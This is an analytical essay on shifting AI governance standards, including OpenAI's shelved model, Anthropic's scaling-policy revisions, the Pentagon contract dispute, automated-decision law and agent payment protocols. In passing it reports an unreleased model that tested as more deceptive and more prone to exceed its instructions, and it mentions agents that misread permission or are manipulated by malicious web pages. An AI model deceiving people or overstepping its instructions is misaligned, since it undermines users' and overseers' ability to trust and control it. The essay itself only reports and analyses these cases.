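On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its instructions to complete a task.

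This is good evidence against a cynical account of company standards. OpenAI had a finished product, a launch planned for the following month and strong competitors, but it gave up the release rather than decide that a little more deception was acceptable.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company should not be making this decision. Jackson argues that the public was relying on OpenAI's willingness to fail its own model, and that another company, or OpenAI in a worse financial year, might be less willing. The objection is about who holds the power, so it stands even if OpenAI used that power well.

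A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If it passed the same tests that its predecessor failed, with the same pass mark, OpenAI fixed the model without changing the standard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes alignment tests before the company uses a model internally and further protections before release. Without both models' scores, a description of these stages isn't enough to show whether the standard stayed the same.

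### Anthropic's promise not to train

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version on 24 February 2026, it called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks".

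Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is voluntary, as the old policy was. The old policy's summary described what Anthropic would refuse to do, but Version 3.0 opens with recommendations for the whole industry. It then sets out a safety roadmap and a system of Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review, and puts commitments that depend on competitors in an appendix.

Anthropic said it was keeping what had worked, fixing what had not, and making its decisions more transparent. It also argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's clause rests on similar reasoning. Competition was therefore a main reason for the change, as Anthropic acknowledged. The limits of existing safeguards probably mattered too, because a company that could easily meet its own conditions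 would have little need to relax them.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. This is reasonable. The American directives in Vietnam that stayed in soldiers' pockets protected few villagers and made the policy look better than it was. But the original promise was also meant to make Anthropic hurry, since the company could not proceed until its safeguards were ready. A policy that can be relaxed when the safeguards are late does not create that pressure. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

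A smaller change to Anthropic's policy is more awkward for the company. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of protections. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version had narrowed those protections. They no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Guarding against such insiders is very difficult, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. The timing suggests that the approaching release influenced the change, but does not prove it.

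Outsiders could find this change because Anthropic publishes old versions of the policy with marked-up comparisons. But keeping up is becoming harder. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in 134 days, about one revision a month, after making only three revisions in the policy's first two years.

### A threshold declared early

The policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. It applies whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

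This was the cautious choice. There is no agreed way to measure how much of a laboratory's progress comes from its own models, so Anthropic could have argued about the measurement for months. Waiting for an unmistakable effect would also have meant taking precautions after they were needed.

Five days earlier, however, the independent evaluator METR had already reported an effect like the one Anthropic said it expected. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research had probably caused most of the speed-up, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

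The wording may mean that Anthropic acted before it had to, or that it had crossed the line without quite conceding it. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to tell investors that its progress is accelerating. The declaration shows that Anthropic did not wait for certainty, but we can't tell from the record which of these motives mattered most.

### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic kept a stricter rule in its dispute with the Pentagon and lost business over it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

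In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, in a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

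Anthropic imposed the weapons restriction partly because it did not believe that Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the consequences of a mistake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. It also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

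Anthropic's representatives met Hegseth on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the company's safety policy took effect. The court's account does not connect the two events, and the two documents deal with different risks. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply its product. These threats are hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply chain risk.

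The department's supporters have a serious argument, because a commander who builds an operation around software needs to know that it will keep working. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank aligned with the administration, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a software company to decide how a country fights.

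But "lawful" and "reliable" are different tests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot, so a use of Claude could satisfy its rule on human judgement and still be beyond what the model can do. A military lawyer could fairly reply that "lawful" covers reliability too, because firing an unreliable weapon near civilians is already unlawful. Even then, somebody has to judge whether the model is reliable enough, and the new clause moved that decision from the company that trained and tested it to the customer that wanted to use it.

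The old clause was also weaker than the dispute suggests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or directly see how the department used Claude.

### Where the Pentagon case stands

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, the California court set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also said the department was free to choose another vendor.

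On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, even if it has no remote switch. In the majority's view, the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

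Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it was aimed at deception, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary purpose of a law about sabotage, though the majority is right that the definition does not mention motive. The majority's reading puts a supplier that openly refuses in a category that most people would associate with spies and saboteurs.

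On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. The second designation stands in the meantime.

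The department has meanwhile found other suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

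The department changed its standard mainly because it wanted control, and competition among suppliers made that possible. Nothing in the court's account suggests that officials had new evidence that AI could handle autonomous killing. Anthropic, however, saw AI's limits as a reason to keep a restriction.

### Automated decisions in Europe and Britain

Lawmakers have been loosening a much older restriction on automated decisions. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people, with three exceptions, the "right not to be subject to" significant decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, had already gone further in its Data (Use and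 Access) Act 2025.

| | When software may make a significant decision alone |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | On the same three grounds, but a contract can make it necessary even if a human could have decided |
| UK Act, 2025 | Generally, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records |

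The Commission presented its change as a clarification, and the existing wording was unclear. If "necessary" means that no human could have made the decision, hardly any automated loan decision qualifies, because bank clerks made such decisions for a century. But the proposed wording resolves the doubt in the company's favour. It would let a lender automate because automation is cheaper, without showing that it is needed. The November text was an opening position, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree before it could become law.

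In Britain, an organisation used to need one of the three grounds before letting software decide. Now it can usually go ahead if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and ask for a human to step in. This is a mild reversed burden. The safeguards could have helped people who received Robodebt notices, but they help only those who notice that something is wrong and have the energy to complain. In Michigan, many people accused of fraud never received a notice.

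The British Act does improve one definition by treating a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an official who clicks through a list should not count. Enforcement will matter a lot, because if a 20-second approval were enough, an organisation could avoid the safeguards by hiring somebody to approve every decision.

Both governments justified their reforms mainly by growth and simpler rules for business, so cost is the most likely reason for them. Automated decisions may well have improved since 2018, but neither text makes the new freedom depend on how accurate the software is, so a lender with a bad model would benefit as much as one with a good model.

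### Software that prescribes

American law lets a pharmacist dispense most medicines only on a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would redefine "practitioner" so that an AI system could qualify.

Under the bill, a state would have to authorise the system to prescribe, and the Food and Drug Administration would have to clear it. These safeguards make the bill much more defensible than a redefinition alone, because someone would have to examine the system before the new category applied. How much protection they give depends on how thoroughly the agency reviews the system. Schweikert has long argued that technology can lower the cost of health care, so cost was probably the main motive.

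Utah began with a much narrower change. In January 2026, it announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, under an agreement that relaxes the state's usual rules. The software can renew about 190 common drugs, but not painkillers that can be abused or drugs for attention disorders, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class on its own, and the company carries malpractice insurance for the software.

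Doctronic had reported that its software's treatment plans matched those of doctors in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). Those cases didn't test prescription renewal, where the danger is that a patient's kidneys have got worse since the last visit.

The 250 reviews are better evidence because they concern the task itself, but the number is small. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard:

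1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The real number is probably far lower because most renewals are routine, but to find out, the state would have to keep checking a sample after the first 250.

Utah's trial is mostly an honest restriction. The state limited the machine to an easier task and required someone to check it, and the insurance puts part of the cost of mistakes on the company. Comparing the machine with a perfect doctor would miss the harm to patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. The motives were cost and access. Evidence about safety could not have been the reason for starting the trial, because the trial was supposed to produce that evidence.

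### Opting out in a form a crawler can read

Under ordinary copyright law, someone who wants to copy a work needs the owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive reversed this for the automated analysis of text and images. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for such analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, owners must do this "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". AI developers now rely on this exception to train their models, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires them to have a policy for respecting the reservations.

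Here the law reverses the burden, so a copier no longer has to seek permission, and an owner who objects has to say so in a form that suits the copier's software. Owners who say nothing because they have never heard of the rule are counted as having given permission, much as a weapon in Brehm's example might fire on a medic who has no radio beacon, though the owner stands to lose money and control of their work, not their life.

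A German case addressed whether a ban on automated copying is machine-readable if it is written in plain English. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had assembled a huge collection of image links for AI training and had downloaded one of his pictures from a website in 2021. The website's terms, written in plain English, prohibited automated copying. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested in passing that such wording might be machine-readable, since modern AI can understand it. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled against Kneschke and held that the wording had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021.

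The notice did not count as an objection because the crawlers of the time could not understand it, although a person could have done so in seconds. On this reasoning, the burden on owners should shrink as AI gets better at reading.

In practice, the most common signal is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. Each file covers only its own site, so if a fan reposts a photograph elsewhere, the photographer cannot edit the other site's file to list the copy.

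Lawmakers had a good reason for the exception. A researcher who wants to analyse ten million pages can't write to ten million owners, most of whom would not mind. Lawmakers also wanted Europe to keep up with countries that had looser rules. But they set the default in 2019, several years before chatbots trained on these works began to compete with the people who wrote them, so evidence of that harm could not have informed their choice.

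### What counts as a shopper's consent

Payment systems assume that a person presses "buy". When an agent shops on someone's behalf, that assumption fails, and the bank cannot easily tell whether a payment came from an agent following instructions, an agent making a mistake, or a thief. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 partners published the Agent Payments Protocol, a shared technical standard meant to solve this problem.

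The protocol records consent in signed digital documents called mandates. If the shopper is present, the agent fills a basket and the shopper signs for those exact items and their price. If the shopper will be away, they sign a mandate in advance that describes what they want and sets limits, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 each as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then buy anything that fits the mandate.

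The first kind of mandate is close to an ordinary purchase. Under the second, the shopper agrees to a description rather than a particular item. The agent stays within the mandate even if it buys two seats behind a pillar, or seats for the wrong night because the shopper forgot to give a date. When the shopper complains, the merchant can produce a valid signature. The shopper then has to show that the purchase was not what they meant, even though the agent misinterpreted the request.

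Anthropic found a similar weakness in its automatic approval of actions, where the classifier mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. A signed mandate is much better evidence of permission than a remark in a chat log, which is all the shopper and the merchant would otherwise have in a dispute. The mandate also protects the shopper, because an agent that a malicious web page has tricked into buying a television cannot produce a mandate for one.

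OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a competing standard the same month. In its first version, the shopper confirmed each purchase, and the agent received a payment token that worked only for one merchant and up to a set amount. This requires more of the shopper's attention but leaves less to interpretation. If people approve these requests as readily as programmers approved Claude Code's, the extra protection may be smaller than it looks.

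Companies developed both standards because card networks had no way to record what an agent was allowed to do. Competition led them to publish before many people had let an agent spend money, so there was little evidence about which mistakes agents would make or who would pay for them. Consumer law and the card networks' own rules, rather than a technical standard, determine who bears the loss. A bank could choose to treat every signed mandate as final, but the signature does not require it to.
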